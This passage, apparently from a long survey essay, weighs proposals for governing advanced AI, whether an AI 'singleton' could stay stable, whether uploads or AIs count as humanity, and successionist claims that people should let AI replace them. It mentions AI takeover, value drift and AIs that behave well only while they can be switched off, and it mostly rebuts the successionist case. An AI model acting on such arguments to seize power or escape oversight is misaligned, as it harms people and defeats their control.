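| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times faster | Two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times faster | Less than a day |
| 2040, after 99% of chips are destroyed | 100 times | 25 times faster | Two weeks |

Destroying 99% of the chips would only take the world back to 2033. To restore the original pace, the two governments would have to destroy 99.99% of them, and they would still have a backlog of better software. The plan therefore depends heavily on a method of destroying chips that nobody has tested, and both governments would have good reason to cheat.

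The plan is also politically difficult. Alexander argues that China would gain from an enforced tie because it is behind. Critics quoted by Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reply that China would refuse a deal that made American superiority permanent, and that America would refuse one that gave away its lead. One critic can't imagine Canadian voters welcoming thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because America could easily invade it.

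The writer Ramez Naam objects that the plan's effects would be "profoundly authoritarian", though unintentionally, because governments would monitor who computes what. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the disagreement is really about how soon superintelligence will come. In his view, the restrictions would do more harm than good if AI remains an ordinary technology, but if superintelligence is due in 2030, every other option looks even more naive. He suggests that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to slowing down. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because AI companies have already crossed several supposed red lines.

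Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that the plan is too bold. He expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers and proceed anyway, so he prefers to shut down advanced AI development. The AI Futures Project has some sympathy for this view, but thinks a shutdown could give way to another race within a decade or so. The choice depends on whether human-level AI would help solve alignment more than it would endanger people in the meantime, and nobody has good evidence about that yet.

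Kokotajlo recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse, but he doesn't claim it is safe. Rodriguez and Cox report that he and his colleagues see a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt something like it, and that he puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if they do. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid total catastrophe.

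### What people would keep under the plan

Kokotajlo wants AI companies to automate other people's jobs before their own research jobs, so that AI spreads through society before it starts improving itself quickly. This would reduce the danger of an intelligence explosion, but work would still largely disappear. Most workers would lose their jobs, and more than half of American adults have one today.

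People would receive far more in benefits. The citizen's dividend would rise with the supply of compute, from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for steep falls in prices. Governments would limit compute to slow growth to one doubling a year, partly to prevent another arms race. If America and China began with equal economies, and America's grew by 150% a year while China's grew by 100%, America's would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. Other countries would get a share of the wealth in return for following the rules, but would have little say in writing them.

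People's power is harder to judge because it changes in 2040. During the 2030s, they would have much more power than in a race. No single company would control the best AI, voters would have advisers they could trust, and governments could extend the pause if alignment remained unsolved. Kokotajlo also expects social change to be slower than technical change, because people would still think at their usual speed while their AI assistants thought a hundred times faster.

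Once people were confident that AI was aligned, they would hand it what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. Presidents and party leaders would still make everyday policy, but AI would control the nuclear weapons and refuse to help anyone stage a coup. This resembles a constitutional court that can overrule a government, except that citizens can usually change a constitution and judges don't command the army. If AI decides which orders count as a coup, it holds the final power, even if it seldom uses that power.

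Human control over policy might not last much longer. In the Alignment Forum discussion, one of the plan's authors says that by the epilogue "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs". There, every person receives a claim on a share of space, which a commenter puts at a ten-billionth of everything humanity could reach. If humanity could reach about four billion galaxies, each person would get almost half a galaxy. But anyone who couldn't defend their share would depend on AI to enforce the claim.

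An essay from Forethought argues that a good future would involve handing most high-stakes decisions to AI, and that people should mainly worry about choosing the wrong kind of AI. That choice would matter a great deal because it might be the last one people made with full authority.

Continuity is the simplest of the four senses to assess. Survivors could go on living in their present form, perhaps without ageing, and nobody would have to merge with a machine. The plan protects benefits and continuity well if it works, protects power for about a decade, and includes almost nothing to protect work.

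### Leaving AGI unbuilt

Aguirre proposes avoiding most of these losses by not building AGI or superintelligence. He describes AGI as combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A system with only one or two of these can still be very useful. A program that only predicts protein shapes, however well, can't run a company. He wants developers to concentrate on such "Tool AI", which people can control and which makes human experts more effective instead of replacing them.

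Aguirre proposes four measures to bring this about. Developers would have to report how much compute they use. Governments would set hard limits on the compute used to train and run models, and the chips themselves could enforce these limits. Companies whose systems combined all three dangerous properties would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Developers would need strong guarantees of safety before building the most capable systems.

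Under this proposal, people would keep useful work and political power for longer than under Plan A. They would wait longer for some of the benefits, though Aguirre thinks AI tools could deliver most of them. He accepts that humanity might one day build more independent systems, but only after learning how to do so safely and deciding collectively to do it. He and the AI Futures Project therefore disagree mainly about when to build superintelligence and whether human-level AI should help prepare for it.

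Aguirre published his proposal in March 2025, when autonomy was still the weakest of AI's three properties. Since then, Claude has begun to lead some of Anthropic's research. Imposing the limits now would mean taking away some of what companies already use, which is politically harder than forbidding something that doesn't exist. The limits would also have to keep working as chips and software improved, because a model that needs a huge data centre today might eventually need only a room full of computers.

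No government had come close to adopting either proposal by late 2026. The United States relied mainly on voluntary commitments from AI companies, which set no limit on how capable a model can be, and on chip export controls, which may hold China back but don't slow American companies. America and China had no agreement to slow AI down or to let each other's inspectors into their data centres. Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones that slowing America would slow both.

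### Whether any order would last

Even if governments adopted one of these plans, it would protect people only as long as the order enforcing it lasted. Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a single agent or order that holds final power over the world, such as a world government, a dictator, a superintelligence or a group of agents that act as one. The arrangement in Plan A after 2040 comes close to a singleton. Many AI systems, some loyal to different countries, would bargain with one another, but together they would prevent any war or coup that threatened the settlement.

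Bostrom believes a singleton will probably emerge, though he considers the question open. Tivy sets out the reasoning in *God Hates Singletons*. Powerful agents can dominate weaker ones and use what they gain to become more powerful, and better technology lets them do this over larger areas. An AI that could inspect and repair its own mind might also avoid the quarrels and changes of heart that bring down human empires, so whatever it valued could become permanent.

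Tivy thinks that last step is wrong. He treats making an AI benevolent and keeping it benevolent as separate problems, and argues that nobody can solve the second. Values depend on assumptions about the world, and an agent powerful enough to transform the world will make its own assumptions obsolete. His example is liberty, which had a fairly clear meaning in eighteenth-century America but has become ambiguous, partly because it succeeded. An AI instructed to protect human persons might face the same ambiguity when some persons are uploads, copies or half machine.

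He also argues that a large agent can't stay united, because it has to divide its work among parts, and each part acquires interests of its own, as happens within armies and intelligence agencies. Fear of an outside enemy normally keeps such factions together, but a singleton has no outside enemy. Its data centres on the east and west coasts could fight each other, and whichever side kept a promise against its own interests would be at a disadvantage.

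Finally, Tivy points to MIRI, which spent years looking for AI designs that would provably keep their goals and cooperate with their own copies, and largely gave up. Tivy links this failure to mathematical results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show, roughly, that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

The mathematical argument is the weakest of the three. An engineer can't prove that a bridge will never fall but can make a collapse very unlikely, and an AI could likewise trust its successors on strong evidence without a proof. One of the theorems Tivy mentions, Löb's theorem, even helps cooperation in a simple case. In 2014, researchers connected with MIRI used it to prove that two programs will cooperate if each reads the other's code and cooperates when it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. This result is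 far from a plan for governing the world.

Tivy's other two arguments rest on human history, which may be a poor guide to machines. Unlike an emperor, a digital agent could compare its current goals with stored originals, correct any difference, and run identical copies of itself in every department. This would help guard against accidental drift and personal ambition. The agent would still have to work out what an old goal means in a changed world, and that problem is the most convincing part of his case.

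Tivy's conclusion that AGI will cause human extinction if it works goes too far. An AI whose values drift might come to care either more or less about people. If competition pushes its values towards whatever helps it survive, people are in danger when they use more resources than they contribute, but rival AI systems could still protect them to stop one another from taking the people's land. In 1839 the great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, which Belgium could not have defended alone. The guarantee held for 75 years because no power wanted another to control the country, until Germany decided in 1914 that invading was worth the risk.

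If Bostrom is right, people may get only one chance to secure such a promise, because a singleton that began with the wrong values could keep them forever. That favours a long delay, and Alexander accepts one lasting until 2100 if aligned AI says it needs the time. If Tivy is right, neither a singleton nor a permanent ban on AGI can guarantee people's safety, because both would require impossible stability. He recommends slower development and careful training to make the change less abrupt, but doesn't expect human dominance to last.

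Most of the disagreement is about whether people would be safe forever, though people alive today would be content with a few safe centuries. If an AI government had a 0.1% chance each year of abandoning its promise, the promise would have a 90% chance of lasting a century. But machines that think a hundred times faster than people would experience a hundred years in each calendar year. If their values drifted at that pace, so that the 0.1% chance applied to each year they experienced, the promise would have only about a 5% chance of lasting 30 calendar years.

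## What would count as humanity continuing

An AI that kept its promise to protect humanity forever would still have to decide who belonged to humanity. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected machines to surpass people in mind and body within about fifty years. He added that humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on your point of view, though the machines would be the same either way.

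Suppose that by 2200 biological humans have died out because they had fewer and fewer children, not because anyone killed them. Before the last of them died of old age, ten million people had uploaded their minds, and the uploads are still running. AI systems do nearly all the work and make the important decisions. They descend from models that companies trained on human writing, and they still speak English and Chinese, stage Shakespeare and argue about justice.

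Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether humanity had survived, because they were applying different tests.

| Test | What has to continue | Do the uploads count? | Do the AIs count? | Did humanity continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Living members of *Homo sapiens* | No | No | No |
| Persons | Particular people | Only if a person survives uploading | No, they were never any of those people | For ten million people at most |
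| Descent | Anything that people, or their creations, produced | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Values or culture | What people made and cared about, in minds that still care about it | Probably | Only if they hold the values instead of imitating them | Depends mostly on the AIs |

The species test is the easiest to apply, but few people would accept all its results. If humans evolved over a million years into another species that still read our books, most of us wouldn't call that extinction. And if machines kept a few hundred people in a zoo, the species would have survived, but hardly anybody would be satisfied.

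The persons test has the opposite problem. Nearly everyone alive today will be dead in a hundred years, and nobody calls that the end of humanity, because other people will have been born. So the test can't settle by itself whether humanity continues, though it matters a great deal to each person who might upload.

### Whether an uploaded person survives

Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* compares two families of theories about what a person is. Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism, so nobody could survive as software. Supporters of the psychological approach hold that each of us is a mind, which continues as long as enough memories, plans and character traits carry over. They argue that if surgeons moved your brain into another body and your memories went with it, you would probably think that you had changed bodies, not that someone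 else had received your brain.

Moravec made a similar distinction in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986). He rejected "body identity", the view that a person is the material of a particular body. He favoured "pattern identity", the view that a person is the process going on in that body, and called the rest "mere jelly".

His main case is gradual replacement. A robot surgeon writes a program that behaves like a clump of about 100 of your neurons, connects it in place of the clump, and gives you a button that switches between the two. If you notice no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and starts on the next clump. After about 860 million rounds, your whole mind is in the computer, and you did not seem to die at any point.

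Pressing the button can't rule out a loss of experience. The program sends the rest of your brain exactly the signals the neurons would have sent, so you would report no difference even if part of your experience had disappeared. If Pearce is right that digital computers feel nothing, you would keep saying that all was well until you had no experience left. Defenders of uploading reply that it would be very strange for someone's experience to fade while she remained convinced that it hadn't. That is a good reason to doubt that experience would fade.

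Copying is a harder case for Moravec's view. He imagines a machine that scans a traveller, takes her apart, and sends the information to two receivers, each of which rebuilds her from local atoms. On the body view, the machine kills her. Moravec thinks that both travellers are the original, just as a message is still one message when it appears in thousands of books. On his view, they become different people as their experiences diverge, so destroying one immediately would kill nobody, but destroying one after a year would be murder.

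But people, unlike messages, have feelings. If one traveller burns her hand, the other feels nothing, even in the first second. And if each were the original, they would be the same person, although they are standing in different rooms. The philosopher Derek Parfit avoided this problem by arguing that identity is not what matters. On his view, the traveller should care whether her memories, plans and character continue, and they can continue in two people at once.

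Parfit's answer is less comforting when the scan leaves the original unharmed. A doctor might scan you, start the copy, and then explain that it is now safe to kill you. Moravec calls fear of this an "evolutionary hangover from your one-copy past" and compares it to fear of flying. But fear of flying is unreasonable only because passengers nearly always survive, and it is disputed whether you would survive as the copy.

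Moravec also suggests a gentler method, in which you carry a small computer through life, it learns to predict everything you say and do, and it takes over from you after your death. This would blur the difference between the uploads and the AIs in the example, because a model trained on a novelist's forty books and all her letters is already a partial mimic of her. Most people who accept uploading would probably not accept that a mimic continues the person. Moravec's own definition supports them, since it requires the process in a person's head to survive, and a mimic could produce the same sentences by a quite different process.

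The ten million might not remain separate people for long. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) expects uploaded minds to trade memories and skills until each remembers mostly other people's experiences, and ideas such as life, death and identity "lose their present meaning". In *Uploading*, the critic John Filiss quotes Moravec's later remark that a bodiless mind could no longer be considered human, and takes it to refute pattern identity. But someone could survive as a person without remaining human, so the remark doesn't show that. Merging memories is the more serious problem, because it would end the persons too.

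### Whether an AI could be one of us

Sauchelli's larger question is why "us" could not include AI systems. People who write about risks to humanity's survival seldom define "humanity". The philosopher Toby Ord says the term should cover any new kinds of moral agents we create, and his fellow philosopher Hilary Greaves says that evolving into a new species would not in itself be cause for concern. Sauchelli points out that these writers need a definition wide enough to include strange descendants but narrow enough to exclude the AI that worries them.

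One proposal is that humanity consists of *Homo sapiens* and any other biological organisms properly related to it, for example by ancestry and a shared culture. This excludes AIs, but it also excludes uploads, so a transhumanist who hopes to upload can't use it. It also has trouble with milder cases. Suppose the environment deteriorated so badly that people had to replace everything except their brains with machinery. An animalist, who holds that we are biological organisms, would have to say that humanity had died out, even if these people later grew new bodies.

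If we define ourselves as minds rather than organisms, humanity may include AIs. If functionalism is true, an AI with consciousness and the right kinds of memories and plans could be one of us, and we would not necessarily be extinct in a world containing only such AIs. This definition also adds a danger that a biological one would leave out. If memory is essential to us, an event that wiped everyone's memory would end humanity even if every body stayed healthy.

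Sauchelli sets out what follows from each theory without choosing one. He doubts that current AI systems are some of us, because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that makes us who we are. He adds that AIs might deserve moral consideration anyway, as some animals do.

This argument has a gap. We can use a theory of personal identity to judge whether an upload is the same person as someone who lived before, but the AIs in the example don't continue any earlier person. To include them, we have to go from "each of us is a mind" to "every mind of that kind is one of us". By that reasoning, if conscious aliens wiped out the human race, they would be some of us too, and humanity would count as having survived. Something else has to connect the AIs to people, and the obvious candidates are descent and culture.

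The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns includes the body in her definition of humanity, "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", partly because it may matter to people that human bodies are the ones achieving things. Sauchelli replies that she needs a strong reason why such kinship should matter, which seems to ask too much. Parents care about their own children without a further reason, and people don't generally consider them irrational. But someone who doesn't share her preference for human bodies isn't obliged to adopt it.

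### Moravec's "mind children"

In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec argues that intelligent machines could be our descendants because people have two kinds of heredity. Biological heredity passes through DNA, and cultural heredity passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, recently, machines. He says the cultural part already contains far more information and is taking over jobs that biology used to do. In his view, once robots are fully intelligent, culture can survive without biology. These machines would learn our skills and share our goals, so we could regard them as our children, and our genes would be kept safe in a library.

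The amount of information is a poor guide to what matters. A human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, about as much as a few hundred phone photos, but nobody thinks a person's photos are more truly her than her body is.

Descent is also far too weak a criterion for humanity continuing. The AI that kills everyone in *AI 2027* descends from human beings as much as a kind one would, and most parents would be horrified to learn that their descendants would be murderers. Moravec's own machines fit the comparison with children poorly. In the 1994 essay, human voters tax robot companies to pay for everyone's retirement and keep the machines in "disenfranchised bondage". Engineers have designed the machines to enjoy this.

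His argument is better when it relies on the goals and values that the machines would learn from us. But then what matters is whether the machines have those goals and values, and their descent from us matters only because it is how they would get them.

### What it would take for a culture to survive

An AI could preserve a culture in three ways that are easy to confuse. It could store the texts, as a hard disk does. It could understand them well enough to explain a joke in *Much Ado About Nothing* and write a new one. Or it could share the values in them, and treat others fairly even when it would benefit from cheating.

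Training on human writing gives an AI the texts and much of the understanding, but it doesn't guarantee human values. The same model can write a moving sermon and a cruel parody of it, and human writing also contains plenty of cruelty to learn from. So if the AIs of 2200 staged Shakespeare and argued about justice, that would be little evidence that they held those values. We would also need to know whether they acted justly when it was against their own interests.

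It is also unclear how much a culture can change before it becomes a different one. A peasant from 1300 might be appalled by a modern city, yet we usually count ourselves as continuing her civilisation. One reason is that each generation argued with its parents and kept some of their views. AIs that revised human values through similar argument, for reasons people could have followed, would have a better claim to be continuing humanity than AIs whose values drifted because certain values helped them multiply.

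Moravec expects a lot of drift. In the 1994 essay, machines and former humans living in space each have a "constitution" of basic principles that they rarely alter, and natural selection slowly determines which constitutions spread. He still thinks that former humans would remain decent, asking "why choose to become a psychopath?" Cheats would get a bad reputation among beings with excellent memories. That is a reason to be honest with equals, who can refuse to trade with you, but not to be kind to people who have nothing to trade.

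A culture could also fail while the species thrived. KunYuan, who founded an AI company in Singapore, worries about a future in which many people are alive and still approve decisions, but AI has already chosen the evidence, the options and the reasons. He calls this "subjecthood death". Someone who values human judgement more than human bodies could reasonably consider it a greater loss than a future in which a few uploaded minds still made their own judgements.

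### Roden's disconnection thesis

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) asks when a descendant of ours would stop being human. He first distinguishes the species *Homo sapiens* from the "Wide Human", the whole system that people form with their languages, laws, cities, farm animals and machines. For example, a financial market needs people to run it, and people need a number system invented by others to do long division. Anything that depends on this system to keep working and also contributes to it is human in this wide sense, including a toothbrush.

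The definition of descent is equally wide. A being is a wide descendant if some part of the system, or an earlier wide descendant, produced it by technical means. This includes genetically edited children, uploads, AIs, and AIs that other AIs design.

A wide descendant becomes posthuman when technical changes let it leave the system, so that it can function and reproduce on its own. Its descendants are posthuman too. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) explains that it must also be an agent, since otherwise every discarded phone would qualify. Its intelligence doesn't matter, so even a brilliant AI has not left the system if it needs people to make its chips. Cotra's test of whether AIs could keep copying themselves if every human died is close to a practical version of this criterion.

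This account does not mention reason, emotion or any other essence that all humans share. Roden thinks that biology does not need such essences, and that a posthuman might lose something central to us, such as thinking in sentences, while gaining an ability we have no word for. He does not claim that posthumans would be better than us.

The thesis gives an awkward result for the world of 2200. The AIs manage without biological humans, so they seem to have disconnected from humanity. Yet they never separated from the human world. The people died, and the languages, laws and machines carried on around the uploads. *The King of Weird Futures*, a blog essay on Roden, points out that if people are inseparable from their technology, whatever grows out of it may be a continuation of humanity. Roden could answer that the AIs disconnected much earlier, when they first became able to do without people,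 and that nobody might have noticed. He concedes in the 2018 paper that his thesis has no criteria for telling when a disconnection occurs.

### Whether we can know what posthumans would be like

Roden also argues that nobody can know beforehand what posthumans would be like. Many different technologies might produce them, and only a working prototype can show for certain that a technology works. He expects their important features to be "emergent", meaning that people can discover them only by letting the process run. In the nineteenth century, no forecaster could have foreseen that George Boole and Gottlob Frege's work on formal logic would make programming languages possible, or what would follow from that. Once the first posthumans existed, people could study them and predict what similar ones would do. He sees no reason to think that they would be incomprehensible in principle.

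He concludes from this that we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them, since we can judge them only after they exist and our own work may produce them. But that judgment may come too late to act on. A review of his book *Posthuman Life* notes that posthumans could be agents without being *moral* agents, which might mean the end of morality as we know it. People who discovered this by experiment would have no obvious way to undo it.

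If Roden is right about the limits of prediction, confident forecasts on both sides are hard to justify. Moravec can't know that former humans would stay decent, and Tivy can't know that a class without power "always" gets phased out, since all his examples are human.

The limit doesn't apply to everything, though. Most of the losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe would happen while machines still depended on people, so nothing would yet have left Roden's wide system. Economists can forecast wages in that period without knowing what a posthuman would want. Physical needs are also fairly predictable, because any machine civilisation will use energy and materials, whatever its thoughts are like.

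When Roden wrote, he could only speculate about posthumans, such as swarms of tiny processors or minds without language. Today the most likely prototypes are AI systems that learned from human writing and that researchers can test. By Roden's own argument, that should make prediction easier. But researchers can test these systems only while people can still switch them off, and an AI that behaves well then may behave differently once it is independent. Roden's argument leaves the most uncertainty about whether independent machines would keep people around. That is a reason to distrust any forecast near 0% or 100%, though it doesn't make the odds even.

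### Whether there was ever a separate human

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles and the philosopher Rosi Braidotti would question the choice between AI including humanity and displacing it, because in their view no self-contained human being ever existed for machines to replace. Critical Posthumanism, a website devoted to this school, describes a person as an "assemblage" who always operates within a network of things. Thinking takes place in the brain, but it depends on everything the body meets. *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens* (2018) notes that Braidotti finds an agency in life that isn't specifically human, which she calls *zoe*. In *Bacteria to AI* (2025), Hayles credits every form of life with some cognition, and *When We Became Posthuman*, an interview with her in Right Click Save, treats humans and AI as already inseparable.

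Hayles would probably be uneasy about the world of 2200, although you might expect someone with these views to accept a change from one mixture of people and machines to another. According to *Everybody has No Body* (2009), a set of reading notes on her *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), Moravec's account of mind transfer horrified her. She objects to treating a mind as information that can pass from a body to a computer without loss. If thinking depends on having a body, the ten million uploads lost a great deal when they gave theirs up.

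The claim that humans were never separate from other organisms and technology is largely true, but humans could still be replaced. A coral reef is a tangle of animals and the algae living inside them, and it can die even though no sharp line divides it from the sea. Likewise, a person depends on language, bacteria and a phone, but all three could remain after the person is gone.

The philosopher David Rose raises a different objection. In *The discipline and the normative deficit*, he accepts much of the attack on human exceptionalism but asks why anybody should act on it. When critical posthumanists object that ranking humans first has led to oppression, they appeal to autonomy, liberty and equality, which are humanist values. Rose also thinks that Hayles and others confuse humanism with one narrow version of it, in which people are isolated individuals who own themselves and compete in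 markets. He argues that unless critical posthumanists replace the values they reject, they can't say why intelligence should or shouldn't move to machines.

A critical posthumanist can reasonably answer that she keeps the values and drops only the idea that they apply to humans alone. She can therefore still mourn the last biological people as particular living creatures, for the same kind of reason that she would mourn the last elephants.

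### Torres on who favours extinction

Torres thinks the recent attention to successionists hides a larger group. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres separates the first step, creating or becoming posthumans, from the second, letting them replace our species.

| View | Who the posthumans are | What happens to biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| AI successionism | Independent AIs that people build from scratch | They give way |
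| Replacement by transformed humans | People who have merged with machines or uploaded | They give way |
| Coexistence | Either kind | They live alongside posthumans |

Torres calls both of the first two views "pro-extinctionist", and argues that many transhumanists who dislike successionism belong in the second row. Torres is skeptical of those who say they want coexistence, arguing that posthumans would run everything, unaltered people would be useless and in the way, and our species would therefore "obviously" die out. Torres cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as an example of such a transhumanist. Amodei has written that uploading might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits, though he also says that it carries risks. Torres accepts that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the species should die out.

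That admission matters because expecting a result is different from favouring it. Someone who campaigns for a new motorway knows that people will die on it, but she isn't in favour of their deaths. The distinction would matter little if extinction were nearly certain and everyone knew it. Torres's charge therefore depends on the word "obviously", and Roden's argument is a good reason not to use it. A civilisation in space could also leave Earth to biological humans while giving up very little.

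In his 1994 essay, Moravec worked out a version of coexistence in some detail. People may improve their biology within broad limits and stay on Earth with a vote and an income. Anyone who wants to go further must give up legal standing as a human being and leave the planet, but receives enough money to set up a home in space. The people who left could soon become far more powerful than those who stayed, and Earth would have to rely on loyal robot companies to defend it. Moravec had been less hopeful for the people left behind in *Mind Children* (1988), where he described a world in which the human race had been "swept away by the tide of cultural change", according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s* book. His work could therefore be used to support either Torres's case or the transhumanists'.

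Much of this disagreement comes from using different tests for whether humanity continues. Torres's test is whether the species survives, while many transhumanists look to the survival of persons and expect to be among the survivors. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, retells a guest's account of a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host marvelled that his generation would be the last to need to think about having children biologically, since people could now upload themselves instead. The story is second-hand and the technology doesn't exist, but the host evidently didn't think he was describing anyone's extinction, since he and his guests would still be there. In the world of 2200, ten million uploads would amount to about one person for every 830 alive today. The other 829 could continue only through descendants or a culture, if those mattered to them.

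## Whether humanity ought to give way to AI

Successionists think humans would have little cause to complain about being replaced, provided that whatever replaced them was better. Their view combines a forecast that AI will take over with a moral claim that people should let it, or even help. Someone can accept either claim without the other. For example, a person who expects governments to prevent a takeover by banning advanced AI could still consider the ban a tragedy.

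### Sutton's forecast

Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. He set out the forecast in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and gave four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view that prevails, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
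3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to people who have augmented themselves with it. Patel accepted all of this, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it would hold even if people with brain implants ran the world or if machines took over only after ten thousand years.

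Countries might be able to stop AI in the near future even without a world government. In 1987, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely did so. Countries or companies would have much more to gain from cheating on a ban on superintelligence, but very few companies can make the chips it needs, which would make a ban easier to enforce. But the ban would have to last forever to prove Sutton's forecast wrong, and that would be hard for any human agreement.

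Researchers may not need to understand how intelligence works, because companies already build very capable models without fully understanding them. The current race between those companies also does not suggest that they would choose to stop at human level.

Sutton's claim that the most intelligent beings will gain power is more doubtful, since the most intelligent people in a country seldom lead it. Sutton could reply that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a better guide than the gaps between humans, and that humans do control the chimpanzees' forests. But humans took control because they wanted the land, and a machine could be brilliant at research without any interest in ruling. Power would then stay with whoever directed the machine. People might still hand power to machines step by step because it was profitable, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Succession is therefore likely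 enough to plan for, but calling it inevitable is too strong.

### Why Sutton welcomes it

Sutton also encourages people to feel good about succession. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, he says, so building an intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities. He asks his listeners to take the point of view of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Until now, intelligent beings have come from replication, and parents can make a child without knowing how its mind works, but designers who understood a mind could change it deliberately.

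Engineers train the AI that companies are building by letting a program adjust billions of numbers until the results improve, and they can't fully explain what comes out. In that respect they are more like parents than like the designers of a bridge. Even if Sutton is right that a great transition is under way, its size doesn't make it good, since the asteroid that wiped out most of the dinosaurs also began a new stage in the history of life.

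Sutton thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or to see them as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship wouldn't settle the matter, because the Nazis were human too, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about giving it power. Sutton answered that most people already have little say over nuclear weapons or governments, and that he considers the present state of the world "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel pointed out that Russians under the tsar also had good reasons to want change, but should have asked what kind of change before they supported a revolution.

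Patel's argument is stronger. If ordinary people have too little influence, the obvious remedy is to give them more, and succession would take away the little they have.

Patel and Sutton ended up closer than their starting positions suggested. Patel proposed treating AI as sensible parents treat children, by teaching it to be honest and to refuse harmful requests but not planning its whole career. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone shares, but he agreed that parents try to teach general principles and added that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". People are entitled to refuse a voluntary change, which is hard to reconcile with the remarks Truthdig attributes to Sutton, that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist.

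### Faggella's worthy successor

Sutton says little about which machines should inherit the world. Daniel Faggella, in *Richard Sutton*, an episode of his podcast *The Trajectory*, asks what kind of posthuman future people should be moving towards and how they should define and create a "worthy successor". He also organised the New York symposium at which Brad Carson found himself outnumbered. His talk there, as Vox reports it, amounts to this argument:

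1. Consciousness makes experience and moral value possible, and the universe may contain nothing rarer or more precious.
2. Humanity matters as a torch that carries this flame.
3. AI might carry the flame much further, with experiences and kinds of value that people can't imagine.
4. People should favour whatever carries it best.
5. If such an AI is possible, people should therefore let it take over, even if humanity ends.

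Faggella's two main requirements for a worthy successor are that it be conscious and that it keep expanding "potentia", roughly the range of powers that living things have for acting and surviving. A conscious AI that spent eternity repeating a single pleasant moment would therefore fail. The AI that kills everyone in *AI 2027* would not obviously qualify either, so Faggella can oppose a careless race to superintelligence as firmly as any critic of succession.

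The astrophysicist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, takes a similar view in The Trajectory's episode *Martin Rees*. He regards humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and artificial minds that design their own successors. He thinks the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a more varied future, not losing our species. According to the episode's title, he thinks people should step aside if the machines are conscious.

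The image of passing a torch does not support replacing humanity, because one torch can light another without going out. If conscious machines would be wonderful, that is a reason to create them, but replacing people needs a further reason. Machines could leave Earth alone and still use almost all of the Sun's light, so removing humanity would add very little to the value they produced. If machines and people came into conflict over land in the early years, that would be a poor reason to end humanity permanently.

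Faggella's argument also gives a reason to wait. The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years, so a delay of 1,000 years would use up about 0.00002% of a solar civilisation's time. The greater danger is that civilisation might collapse before it created a successor. If the yearly risk of collapse is 0.1%, the chance of getting through a century is about 90%. Waiting a century would then be worthwhile if it raised the chance of getting the successor right from 50% to more than about 55%. That seems a modest gain to expect from a hundred years of research, given that nobody can yet reliably tell whether a machine is conscious.

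Any list of valuable qualities may also leave something out. One critic imagines a salesman who offers to replace a forest with plastic trees. You say you like the greenness, the birdsong and the smell, and he promises more of each. You would probably still refuse, because you couldn't list everything you value about the forest, and his replacement would keep only what was on the list. A defender of succession can answer that a better forest needn't be plastic. It might have taller trees, more animals and no mosquitoes, and many people would welcome it. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out improvements, but it's a good reason to distrust anyone who would exchange all of humanity for two properties.

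### Whether intelligence brings value

Successionists usually assume that a more intelligent being matters more, or at least would run things better. *Superhuman Moral Standing*, an essay on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, groups theories of moral standing by the trait that is supposed to make a human matter more than a dog. If that trait is the richness of human pleasures and pains, a machine capable of vastly more happiness might deserve much more weight than a person. A machine with far greater powers of reason might also deserve more weight if the trait is the ability to reason about duties. Other theories base moral standing on the capacity to flourish, for example in close friendships.

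Intelligence is directly relevant only to the theory about reason. A machine could prove every theorem people have wondered about yet have no pleasures or friends. People also don't apply this theory to one another, since almost nobody thinks a physicist's life counts for more than a cleaner's. A successionist can reply that the gap in intelligence between two people is tiny, and that most of us do rank humans above mice. But moral standing might stop increasing once a being can plan its life and understand what it would lose by dying. Humans would then matter more than mice, but just as much as a superintelligence.

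Being better at morality wouldn't give the machines a right to take over either, just as a neighbour who is kinder and wiser than you may deserve your admiration but has no right to your house.

### Whether the successor would be conscious

Faggella and Rees both make succession depend on whether the machines are conscious, which is sensible because a universe of machines that felt nothing might contain nothing good. Pearce thinks digital computers can never be conscious, while functionalists think they can be. Asking the machines wouldn't help much, because a model trained on human writing can describe a sunset movingly whether or not it has experienced anything.

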